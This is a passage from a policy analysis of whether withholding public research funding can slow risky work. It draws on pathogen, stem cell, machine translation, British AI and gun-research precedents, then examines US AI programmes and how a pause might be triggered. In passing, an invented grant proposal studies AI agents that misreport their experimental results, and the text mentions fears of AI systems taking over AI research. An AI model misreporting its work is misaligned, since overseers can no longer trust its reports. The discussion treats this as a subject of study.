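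Exemptions limit this harm, but they also weaken a pause. Ten of the 21 projects affected by the first pause eventually received exceptions, and the 2017 policy exempted surveillance work. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected that a new virus is just as dangerous when it is made for surveillance. But a pause without exemptions could block urgent research during an outbreak. The 2026 policy offers faster review in emergencies but no waiver for research it bans.

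### The dispute over definitions

Both sides complain about the definition of gain-of-function research. Taken literally, the term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the biomedical literature that found about 20,100 papers using the term. Only 145 of these appeared to concern dangerous work as defined by the seven outcomes, and 86 of the 145 reported experiments. The researchers also found 62 papers in which a transferred gene gave a microbe of another species some harmful ability, but only a dozen of those used the term. An official who searched for the term to find dangerous projects would therefore find mostly harmless ones and miss many dangerous ones.

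Critics suspect NIH of exploiting this ambiguity, and their main example is a grant that supported work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers there gave a known coronavirus the spike proteins of other bat coronaviruses and tested the hybrids in mice with a human receptor. NIH decided that the 2014 pause did not apply. It did require the researchers to stop and report back if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original virus. An informal committee inside NIH gave guidance on which proposals the pause covered, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by a campaign group. Some of the hybrids later proved more harmful to the mice. (NIH states that they differed too much genetically from the virus behind COVID-19 to have become it.)

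At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who headed its infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein thinks Paul was using the term for research that makes a virus more harmful, while Fauci was using it for research that required the special review. Epstein concludes that NIH was entitled to its decision because the rules called for a judgement. That is a fair defence of the officials, but it doesn't answer the critics' larger complaint that the agency paying for the research also decided whether the restriction applied.

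Virologists object to vague rules for the opposite reason. If they can't tell what is allowed, they may avoid whole topics. Experts called the 2025 order vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Even Lipsitch, who wants tighter control, thinks agencies could apply the 2026 policy in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive", as Reardon (2026) reports in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The U.S. government presents the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. One policy is simpler, but researchers and NIH's own policy office reportedly struggled to apply the 2025 criteria consistently, and the 2026 policy keeps the same seven outcomes. Over time, decisions by the new review body may clarify what those outcomes mean.

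The breadth of the criteria may partly explain the odd list of projects suspended in 2025. Of the 86 experimental papers that Godbold and colleagues identified, 47 dealt with drug resistance, mostly in fungi and bacteria. A rule against conferring resistance covers such work even when the microbe is unlikely to cause a pandemic. But broad criteria don't explain why the list had so few virus projects, so Ebright could still be right about under-reporting.

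A list of named viruses, like the one used in 2014, is easy to apply but omits any pathogen that its drafters did not think of. A test based on an experiment's expected results has no such gaps, but someone has to predict those results, often researchers who want the money and officials who support the field.

### Why withholding money could work at all

Despite these weaknesses, the government could stop projects because it was paying for them. The virologist Michael Imperiale, a former member of the biosecurity board, told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide did the most worrying research. Only a handful were in the United States, where NIH had historically funded the work, so a decision at one agency could affect almost the whole American field. These numbers are one scientist's estimate, and the amount of privately funded research is unknown. GAO has long recommended that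 a single federal body assess the risks of high-containment laboratories, including private research on potential pandemic pathogens. The government had not acted on this recommendation by December 2025.

Private companies also had little reason to take over, since they would have had to pay for secure laboratories and risk blame for an accident, with no obvious product to sell. Defenders of research that makes flu viruses more transmissible mostly promise knowledge that may help others design vaccines or recognise dangerous mutations years later, and under the 2013 rules researchers were expected to share that knowledge widely. Other funders may be more willing to step in when research promises treatments, as with stem cells.

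Finally, most of these researchers work at universities that need federal money for their other biology research. Even if a donor offered to pay for a banned experiment, the university would have to report the work, and if it broke the rules it could lose federal funding worth far more than the gift. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, expect to sell their results and don't need federal grants to fund their other work.

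## When does other money replace the public money that is withdrawn?

When a government stops paying for research, private, state, charitable or foreign funders may make up some of the lost money. Replacement is the share they make up. The flu laboratories had few other funders, which is largely why the pathogen pauses could stop projects. American researchers working with human embryonic stem cells after 2001 had many other funders, and their output recovered within about six years. Machine translation in the 1960s, British AI in the 1970s and gun-injury research in the 1990s had fewer and declined for longer, although the loss of money probably explains less of the decline than people often assume.

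### The stem cell restrictions of 2001

Researchers hoped to use embryonic stem cells to study and eventually treat diseases, because these cells can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types. But obtaining a new line, a population of the cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, required destroying a human embryo. In 1995 Congress prohibited federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin therefore used money from a biotechnology company, Geron, to isolate the first human lines in 1998.

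In August 2001 President Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on human embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, but not on any derived later. The restriction, which President Obama lifted in March 2009, did not apply to private, state or local money. Only 21 of the older lines were available for federally funded work, according to *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines*.

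Bush's stem cell policy was less restrictive than its reputation suggests. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that it gave researchers their first clear route to federal money for human embryonic stem cell work, because the Clinton administration had invited proposals but never made a grant. Federal spending on this research reached about $24 million in 2005. A pause on existing grants would take away money researchers already had, so it might do more damage than Bush's policy, which mostly withheld money they had hoped for.

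Researchers could use other money, but a dollar of it paid for less research than a federal dollar would have, because anyone who also had federal grants had to keep work on the newer stem cell lines in a physically separate laboratory. In *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist that he was limiting his work in the field because it took so much time and drew resources from other projects.

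### Did American research fall behind?

Over the whole decade, the ban apparently did not hold back American research on human embryonic stem cells. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015), Vakili, McGahan and colleagues identified 1,847 papers on these cells published up to 2010. They compared the authors' countries with those in two unrestricted fields, other stem cell research and RNA interference, a method for switching off genes also pioneered by American scientists in 1998. If the ban had held Americans back, their share of the embryonic stem cell papers should have been smaller than their share of the others. It was 34%, compared with 31% for other stem cell research and 34% for RNA interference.

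Furman and colleagues looked at individual years and found a sharp early drop. They started from 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, and counted the later American and foreign papers that cited them. In simplified form, they tracked the ratio

(US ÷ foreign papers citing the stem cell work) ÷ (US ÷ foreign papers citing the RNA interference work)

and checked how far it fell after 2000. Dividing by the second field removes trends that affect American science in general, such as the growth of research in Asia. By this measure, American stem cell output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002–2003 and 29% below it in 2004–2007. By 2007 they could no longer distinguish the gap from zero.

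The drop in 2001 looks too fast for the ban to have caused it. Bush announced the policy in August, and Furman and colleagues assume that six months to a year pass between starting a project and publishing it. They attribute the early fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put funding proposals on hold. That is plausible, but it would mean that some of the measured effect came from researchers not knowing what the policy would be.

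The early drop is consistent with the steady share over the decade because scientists published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after Thomson's discovery. A ten-year average therefore mostly reflects the later years, when American output had recovered. Vakili and colleagues also noticed a lag in the early 2000s.

The result also depends on what counts as stem cell research, since a paper can cite Thomson without using the cells. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) counted only studies that used the cells in experiments, and found an American share of 41.2% in 2002–2006 and 41.6% in 2007–2011. Löser, Kobold and colleagues also doubt that RNA interference is a fair comparison, because any molecular biology laboratory could take it up, while stem cells were scarce and hard to keep alive.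 But both periods in their count begin after the ban, so the steady share cannot show how much ground Americans had already lost by 2002.

The ban could have had a larger effect than these totals show on the work it targeted most directly, the derivation of new stem cell lines. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that only 94 of 993 papers dealt with derivation. From 1998 to 2008, the American share of derivation research was 24%, compared with about 30% for the whole field. Vakili and colleagues cite this as a reduction of 6.12%, but that is the difference in percentage points, and the American share was about a fifth lower in derivation than in the whole field.

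The fall was steeper right after the ban. The American share of derivation research dropped from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–2005, then recovered to 27% in 2006–2008. But Americans contributed to only two derivation papers in the first period, five in the second and thirty in the third. If they had kept their 25% share in 2002–2005, they would have contributed to about nine papers, so the drop amounts to about four papers.

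Moon and Cho don't think Americans derived fewer lines simply because they had enough, since researchers actively used only four of the 21 approved lines. This isn't a strong argument, because Löser and colleagues had already found that laboratories in countries without the ban also preferred a few familiar lines. Four lines may have been enough for a lot of research.

### Who paid instead?

Private donors and companies were the first to replace the withdrawn public money. Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding roughly equalled public funding in the years after the ban, though they warn that precise figures are hard to get. The money went mainly to famous universities. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Across the period, output fell by about 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions.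 From 2004 on, output had almost completely recovered at the top universities, but it never quite did at the others.

State governments followed more slowly. New Jersey was the first to fund research projects, in December 2005, after the recovery had begun. States provided $250 million in 2007, according to Vakili and colleagues, which is nearly three times the $88 million NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells in fiscal 2008. However, Furman and colleagues cite a report that only a limited part of the money states had approved had become research grants by 2007, so the $250 million may overstate what laboratories had received.

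State money seems to have made a difference eventually. Publication trends were similar in states with and without funding programmes until about 2007. After that, output rose in the states that had started funding early and fell in those that never did. The early funders included California and Massachusetts, which were already strong in biology, but that alone wouldn't explain why the trends separated only after funding began.

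American scientists also found partners abroad. Nearly 30% of their embryonic stem cell papers had a foreign co-author. They worked with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the two comparison fields. Foreign partners mattered most for deriving new stem cell lines. Moon and Cho found them on 26 of the 37 American papers that did so.

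Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around a funding restriction when their field is exciting, other money is available and they disagree with the reasons for the restriction. All three conditions held for stem cell research. Frontier AI is at least as exciting and has far more private money. AI researchers might resist less, though, since many of them share the worry that would motivate a pause.

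### Countries that did more than withhold money

In Vakili and colleagues' data, the United States contrasts most clearly with ten countries where laws or cultural norms constrained embryonic stem cell research itself. These countries did well in the unrestricted fields but produced only 11% of the embryonic stem cell papers.

| Share of papers, 1999–2010 (RNA interference from 1998) | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
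|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal limits on funding) | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Ten constrained countries, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| 34 countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The data provide some evidence that legal limits restrain research and funding limits don't, but governments did not choose their policies at random. A country whose citizens object to embryo research is likely to restrict it, and may also have fewer scientists who want to do it. The United States also had unusually rich donors and state governments with their own research budgets. A funding ban might have restrained research much more in a country without them.

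The grouping is also debatable. Vakili and colleagues count Japan as constrained, while Moon and Cho count it as permissive. Excluding Japan changes little, since the constrained countries still have only about 7% of the embryonic stem cell papers, against roughly 19% and 15% in the other two fields. Germany banned the derivation of new lines but allowed research on existing ones, and Löser and colleagues found that its output grew between 2007 and 2011. Even a strict law may therefore slow a field rather than stop it if part of the work remains legal.

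Other stem cell research is also a poor comparison. Scientists who couldn't get money for work on human embryonic cells could switch to mouse or adult cells, often in the same laboratory, so the restrictions may have affected that research too. Furman and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a comparison with RNA interference, a field that few stem cell researchers could switch to. But no field perfectly matches what stem cell research would have been without the restrictions.

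### Machine translation after 1966

In the 1950s and early 1960s, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for research on machine translation, mainly to read Russian documents. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the field. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the committee's report of November 1966 found no prospect of useful machine translation in the near future, and that substantial US funding ended for about twenty years. The committee thought the government was getting too little for its money, and had no safety concerns.

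Few others had a reason to take over the funding. Raw machine output took about twice as long to read as a good human translation. The committee calculated that paying a human translator was cheaper once a document had more than 20 readers. At Georgetown University, which had the best-known project, correcting the output by hand took slightly longer and cost more than translating from scratch. Human translators were also plentiful. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

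The report caused only part of the decline. Hutchins notes that projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and that Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. Work continued after the report at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975, and the German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978. Research also continued in Europe and Japan.

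The report also damaged the field's reputation. Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful", and researchers at a 1984 conference were still discussing whether they might face another ALPAC. The field's poor reputation presumably discouraged private funders too, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lost money from the effect of the report's verdict. New approaches revived the field in the 1980s, as Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation*. By then translation also had larger commercial uses, which the committee had ignored because it looked only at the needs of American scientists and government agencies.

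### British AI after 1973

British AI researchers depended heavily on the Science Research Council, which McCarthy describes as the main funder of British university science in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to assess the field. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he concluded that factory automation had brought real gains and that computers had helped psychology and neurology, but he was dismissive of most "pure" AI research.

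Historians of AI have often blamed Lighthill for the "AI winter" that followed in Britain. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, uses archival papers to show that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start. An overview published with the *Lighthill Report* (1973) also mentions pressure from Edinburgh, one of the two main AI groups, to buy an American computer. The council may already have been sceptical about the cost, in which case Lighthill gave it a reason for cuts it might have made anyway.

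AI research at Edinburgh also suffered from problems within the university. Lighthill later claimed that internal difficulties had driven away two leading researchers, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, and that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI there to flourish. He had reason to defend his report, but a sociologist whom Agar cites also describes hostility from other departments, which resented the AI group's publicity and light teaching load. The loss of council money was probably an important cause of the decline, but nobody can say how much of the decline would have happened without it.

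The setback eventually ended. In 1982 two reviewers recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's AI staff and facilities. A funder that controls most of a field's money can slow the field down and later rebuild it when its priorities change.

### Gun-injury research after 1996

In 1996 Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a sentence to the federal spending bill that barred the CDC from using its funds to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress cut the agency's budget by exactly the amount it had been spending on firearm injuries. The rule did not forbid research, but it had nearly the same effect as a ban, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*. By 2011 similar language also applied to the NIH.

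Publications declined, but the link to the funding cut is uncertain. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found a decade-long fall that began in the late 1990s or early 2000s, between two periods of growth. This timing fits a cut in 1996, since projects take a few years to produce papers. But the same pattern appeared in the clinical, life and social sciences, which did not all depend on the CDC to the same degree. American gun homicides had also been falling since 1993, which may have made the topic seem less urgent. The cut probably explains much of the decline, though not necessarily all of it.

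*Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* points out that the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, kept funding work on gun violence. But criminal justice research mostly deals with deterrence and investigations, whereas public health researchers study how to prevent shootings by changing social conditions. Even if the institute had replaced every dollar, it would have funded research on different questions.

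Public money returned slowly even after President Obama removed the legal doubt in 2013 by telling the health agencies that they could fund research on the causes and prevention of gun violence. NIH had funded only three studies explicitly about firearm injuries by the time *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* appeared. The CDC and NIH awarded more than $150 million between 2020 and 2022, according to *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*, but the long gap had left the field with fragmented data that were of limited use for national policy.

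### A simple formula

Replacement tends to be high when somebody else badly wants the results, such as patients hoping for a cure or a company hoping for a product. How much a funding pause reduces the targeted work also depends on how much of that work the government was paying for. Suppose that all funders together spend an amount T on it, and that p is the public share. A complete pause withdraws p × T. If other funders make up a share r of that, they put back r × p × T. The loss as a share of all spending on the work is then

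reduction = p × (1 − r)

For frontier AI, p is about 0.01, based on the average public spending and recent private investment compared earlier. If nobody replaced any of the money (r = 0), the work would shrink by about 1%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because companies that spend billions on research could easily cover the difference. Other comparisons gave a higher public share of AI spending in general, but even if p were 0.05 for frontier work, the reduction would be at most 5%.

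A pause that barely affects the companies could sharply reduce funding for a university field. For illustration, if the government pays for half of the field's work and other funders replace 30% of what it withdraws, the field's total funding would fall by 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35, or 35%.

The formula leaves out delay. Other funders need time to raise money and set up laboratories, so r usually starts low and rises. If the government pays for half of a field and r goes from 0 in the first year to 0.3 in the second and 0.6 in the third, the reduction shrinks from 50% to 35% to 20%. Stem cell research followed a similar pattern, with the largest losses coming early. A pause meant to gain a year or two may therefore work better than one meant to last a decade.

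The formula also measures spending rather than research. Stem cell scientists had to pay for second laboratories, so their replacement money paid for less research. Scientists who lose funding may move into a neighbouring field and make useful discoveries there. A cut could also eventually slow private work by reducing spillovers such as published methods and trained people.

Finally, a funding decision is a signal to other funders, but the formula assumes that they respond only by replacing lost money. ALPAC's verdict probably scared some of them away. The stem cell ban attracted others: researchers and officials in China, India and Brazil saw American reluctance as a chance to get ahead, according to interviews that Vakili and colleagues cite. A safety pause on AI research seems more likely to attract money than to scare it away. ALPAC concluded that machine translation didn't work, whereas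 a government that paused AI research because it was dangerous would imply that the technology was powerful. Some investors and rival governments would take that as a reason to spend more.

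## Which AI work would a funding pause slow, and what would it cost?

A US funding pause would slow AI research at universities and national laboratories, as well as projects that run on public computers. Most of this work applies AI to science, medicine or defence and does little to make frontier models more capable. Some of it is safety testing of those models by people who don't work for the companies that build them. A broad pause would therefore do more harm than good. A narrow pause, or a shift of money towards safety research, would do much less harm.

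### Universities

NSF is the largest federal funder of university computer science. The president's fiscal 2027 request includes $655 million for NSF's AI work, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). That is about a sixth of his total request for NSF, which would cut the agency's budget by 55%.

The NSF project closest to frontier development is probably one led by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to build fully open AI models for fields such as biology and materials science. The work takes many of the same skills as building a frontier model, but the combined $152 million is less than 1% of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025. If a pause stopped NSF's share, outside researchers might lose open models whose internals they could study, while frontier developers could continue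 as before.

Many grants are smaller and more applied. The Army is paying Prairie View A&M University in Texas $9.9 million until 2031 to use AI in manufacturing, communications and cybersecurity, according to the university's *PVAMU awarded nearly $10 million to advance artificial intelligence for national defense* (2026). The Defense Department also gave $150 million to 20 university teams in October 2026 for basic research in many fields besides AI. These awards average $7.5 million over five years and depend on available funds, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026). A pause could therefore cut off a project partway through.

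University research can still advance the frontier when it produces a better training method, but nobody can predict which grants will lead to one.

### National laboratories and institutes

The largest new civilian programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The Department of Energy (DOE) leads the programme, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. DOE began with $320 million in awards, largely to its own national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). By October 2026 the programme had 297 projects. The latest awards, worth $159 million, include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and a system for running particle accelerators (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

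These projects use AI rather than trying to make general-purpose models more capable, so for now, stopping Genesis would mostly delay work on energy, materials and biology. However, software that plans and runs physics experiments might later help automate AI research.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests American and foreign AI models for dangerous abilities and security flaws. The president wants to raise its budget to $27 million in fiscal 2027. Anthropic spent that much on research compute about every two and a half days in 2025. A pause that covered CAISI would not slow the companies, but it would leave the government knowing less about their models.

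### Military programmes

The Defense Department requested $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to fund AI supercomputing and secure data centres, according to *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026). That is about seven times the estimated federal budget for AI research in fiscal 2025, and more than OpenAI spent on compute that year.

Most of this money would buy equipment, not research. The department is working to bring commercial AI models into battle management, threat detection and logistics, according to FedScoop, so it is mainly a customer of the frontier developers. But a government that owned so many chips could train a frontier model itself. Public money would then pay for frontier development directly, and withholding it would matter much more.

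Congress may not provide all of it. A related $4.2 billion request for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" relied entirely on reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple Senate majority pass a budget bill (Defence Blog, *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*). In June, Senate appropriators doubted that another such bill would pass (Novelly, 2026, *'A terrible risk'*). Their defence bill moves nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into regular funding, but it is unclear how much of that is for AI.

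Defence work seems least likely to be paused for safety. Officials who see AI as a military contest with China would probably exempt it, even though it may become the only publicly funded work large enough to affect the frontier.

### Public computers

Free time on a public supercomputer is a form of government funding, because the team using it doesn't have to buy that time. A pause that covered only grants would leave this large source of support in place.

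The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and has supported over 800 projects, according to NSF. The agency is now making it permanent and is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it (Bruch, 2026). In one project, researchers trained a model to recognise insects, weeds and plant diseases. NAIRR also depends on more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft.

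DOE's machines are far bigger. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago is getting one system with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and another, called Solstice, with 100,000. According to Argonne's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, scientists are supposed to use them to train "new frontier models" for open science. The White House requested $1.2 billion for fiscal 2027 for AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, another DOE laboratory (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*).

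The government could easily refuse computing time to an academic project, but it would be harder to refuse companies that helped pay for the machines. According to Tom's Hardware, Oak Ridge hosts two new supercomputers, AMD and its partners pay for the hardware and software, and both sides share the computing power. Argonne says its deal with Nvidia and Oracle also involves shared investment and shared computing power. A pause might therefore breach an agreement with a company.

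### What companies get from the partnerships

In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed memorandums with the Department of Energy about the Genesis Mission (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). OpenAI describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information that could lead to later agreements on specific projects.

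Much of the support goes from the companies to the government. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that 11 of them had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits by October 2026, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. These figures may overstate the cost to the companies, since a credit worth $100 to a customer can cost much less to provide.

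The companies do benefit from the partnerships. Large teams had to include an industry partner to apply for Genesis money, and Wilkinson notes that more companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, laboratories or nonprofits. The frontier developers presumably also value contact with leading scientists and the chance to win future customers. But they don't need these benefits to train their next models, and ending the partnerships could free some of the donated compute for their own research.

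### Which proposals would a pause cover?

A pause on "AI research" would halt government-funded work by crop scientists who use AI to identify weeds. A useful pause would need a test for which projects it covers.

In an invented example, a university team asks NSF for $1.2 million over three years, plus time on a NAIRR computer. The team wants to build AI agents that devise, code and test changes to how language models learn, so that a model can reach the same performance with 20% less compute. One doctoral student will study how often the agents misreport their results. Together, the experiments need 64 chips for 30 days.

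| Trigger | This proposal | What else it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability the research seeks | Covered only if officials list automated AI research as a dangerous capability | Safety tests that push a model to show what it can do | Methods that improve models in general |
| Compute used | Not covered | Very large scientific models, even harmless ones | Better methods that researchers find in small experiments |
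| A method: AI systems doing AI research | Covered | Automated safety research, and perhaps ordinary coding assistants | The same discovery made by people |

A pause triggered by dangerous capabilities would resemble the pathogen policies, which list dangerous outcomes. Officials might list the ability to carry out cyberattacks, help make biological weapons or do AI research without people. A team working on cheaper training could avoid such a rule by truthfully stating that goal, since cheaper training isn't a dangerous ability in itself. But it would make every ability easier to develop.

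A compute trigger is much easier to apply. Suppose it covers projects that use at least 10^26 operations, and that each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second. The team would then use

64 × 10^15 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 operations

which is about 600 times too little to fall under the rule. Solstice, with its 100,000 chips, could reach the threshold in about twelve days. A compute trigger would therefore cover a few huge public projects and almost no university grants. Lowering the threshold a thousandfold would catch this team, but also many projects that merely apply AI to large datasets.

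The method trigger best matches the fear that AI systems will take over AI research, but without a limit it would also cover the many researchers who now use AI to write code. Officials could restrict it to projects in which AI systems choose and run experiments on AI training without a person approving each one. That rule would be reasonably clear, but it would probably cover only a handful of federal grants, because companies do most of this work. In general, a pause that targets dangerous AI research more precisely is likely to cover less publicly funded work.

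### Why safety and capabilities research overlap

The student in the hypothetical proposal needs agents that can do research before she can find out whether they misreport it, so a review panel would have trouble funding the study of misreporting without also funding the agents.

Safety research often helps developers build more capable AI too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research and later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. A test for dangerous abilities can also give developers a score to improve. Research that explains how a model reaches an answer may help one team find deception and another fix a weakness that limited the model's performance.

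Reliability also makes a system more useful. The University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026) describes DOE-funded research on safeguarding the AI that detects faults in the electric grid. If the project succeeds, grid operators will have good reason to rely on AI more. That may be fine for a power grid, but each improvement in the reliability of frontier models could also encourage companies to give them more freedom.

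Budget documents also mix the two aims. The president's request for CAISI would pay for testing models for national security threats, but it describes the increase as a way to accelerate AI innovation and secure American dominance. An official sorting projects by stated purpose could easily misclassify this one.

Reviewers could instead ask whether a project would still be worth funding even if it didn't make any model more capable. The study of misreporting would pass this test but the search for cheaper training wouldn't. Some projects would still be hard to judge, and applicants would soon learn to tailor their proposals to this test.

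### What a broad pause would cost

The most serious loss would be independent checks on the companies. The companies test their own models but also profit from releasing them, so outsiders need some ability to repeat the tests. Without CAISI and university groups, the government and the public would have to rely more on what the companies choose to publish.

NSF says that many researchers already lack the tools to study fundamental AI questions and train students. Its *NAIRR at 2 years* adds that many teams could hardly have done their research without the programme. NSF has an interest in praising its own programme, but the claim is plausible, since few university departments can buy thousands of chips. If public compute disappeared, more academics would have to ask companies for computing credits, and a company could decline to support a study that might embarrass it.

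A pause would also reduce the number of experts outside the companies, some of whom later work for regulators or independent evaluators. Most new AI PhDs already go into industry, so even a modest funding cut could noticeably shrink the group that doesn't. The companies could hire some of the people who lost their funding.

Charitable funders could replace some of the government money for safety research, since they already support much of this research and the sums are small by industry standards. They would find it harder to replace a government evaluator like CAISI, because it can work with classified information about security threats.

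### How researchers have responded to recent cuts

The fights over the US research budget in 2025 and 2026 suggest that a pause lasting into the next budget could meet strong resistance from scientists and their powerful allies in Congress. After Congress rejected the president's deep cut to NSF for fiscal 2026, he asked for a similar one for 2027, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. NSF estimates that the 2027 cut would reduce the share of proposals it funds from 18% to 7%.

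Congressional approval did not guarantee that laboratories received their funding. Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026) reports that lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants, and that he said he did not know the details. The executive branch can evidently slow research by holding up grants, without announcing a pause.

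Researchers also moved quickly towards the money that remained. The Genesis Mission drew more than 5,000 proposals in its first year (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026). Darío Gil, the DOE official who leads it, told Axios that the response was about two and a half times the department's previous record (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). The mission funded 297 projects, a success rate below 6%.

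Some of these applicants surely wanted to work on AI for science anyway. Others may have applied because money elsewhere looked uncertain, and Buntz observed that proposal writers could see White House support for AI and national security. A pause on capabilities research would give researchers a strong reason to call their work safety research, since they can change the description faster than the work itself.

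### A narrow pause, or moving the money

Supporters of a pause can reply that the government could exempt safety research, including evaluation, security and work on controlling AI systems, and let a panel decide the unclear cases. These exemptions would avoid most of the harm from a pause, but the narrower pause would also stop very little AI work.

Redirecting money looks more promising than withdrawing it. A tenth of the AI money requested for NSF would be about $65 million, more than twice CAISI's proposed budget. Good proposals may also be waiting for funding. In 2021, NSF's director told Congress that the agency could fund only half of the proposals that deserved support. That figure covered every field, so it doesn't show how many strong AI safety projects went unfunded. Still, the response to Genesis suggests that many researchers would apply.

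Genesis also shows how quickly a government can redirect research. Kratsios promised $5 billion for AI in science from NSF, NASA and other agencies, even as overall federal research funding was due to fall. But money moved to one field has to come from another. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should not substitute for other agencies' work. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Taking the money from capabilities grants instead of unrelated sciences would avoid Ramzanali's objection, but agencies would again face the problem of telling capabilities research from safety research.

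Neither approach would slow the companies directly. More safety research could help them build safer models, or help a government decide when to stop them. It could also speed up adoption by making models more useful.

### Would a pause send a useful signal?

A pause might influence people it doesn't bind. If the government refused to fund AI systems that improve themselves without human supervision, it would be declaring such work unacceptable. Students might avoid the topic, universities might review it more carefully, and lawmakers might find it easier to restrict private work later. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could cite the decision inside their own companies.

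But companies would judge the signal from a pause partly by what else the government does. The current administration is asking for tens of billions of dollars for military AI and giving out science grants in the name of "Super Intelligence". If it paused a few university projects at the same time, companies would have little reason to think it wanted them to slow down.

Scientists might also suspect political motives behind a pause. Thousands of them, including several Nobel laureates, have criticised a proposed rule that would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which research gets federal money. Kratsios says the change would favour more original ideas and that NSF awards would still depend on merit. Many researchers don't believe him and might distrust an AI pause from the same officials, even if they shared the safety concern.

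The signal would be more credible if the government accepted the same limit. It could refuse to fund unsupervised AI research by AI systems anywhere, including at military laboratories and on DOE's supercomputers. This rule would probably end few existing university grants, so it would do little harm now, and it would still apply if the government later built its own frontier models.

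## Can conditions on public money bind privately funded work?

A funding pause affects only work that the government would have paid for. A funding condition can affect more, because a recipient may have to follow it in all its work, including work funded with its own money. But a recipient can usually avoid the condition by giving up the government money. Most frontier developers can afford to do that, but few research universities can.

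Suppose a company sells a chatbot to one federal agency for $50 million a year and trains its models entirely with private money. The government wants the company to stop unsupervised AI research, in which no person approves each experiment. The government could impose a condition on the whole company, pressure the company's suppliers, or threaten to exclude it from future contracts.

### Conditions on the whole institution

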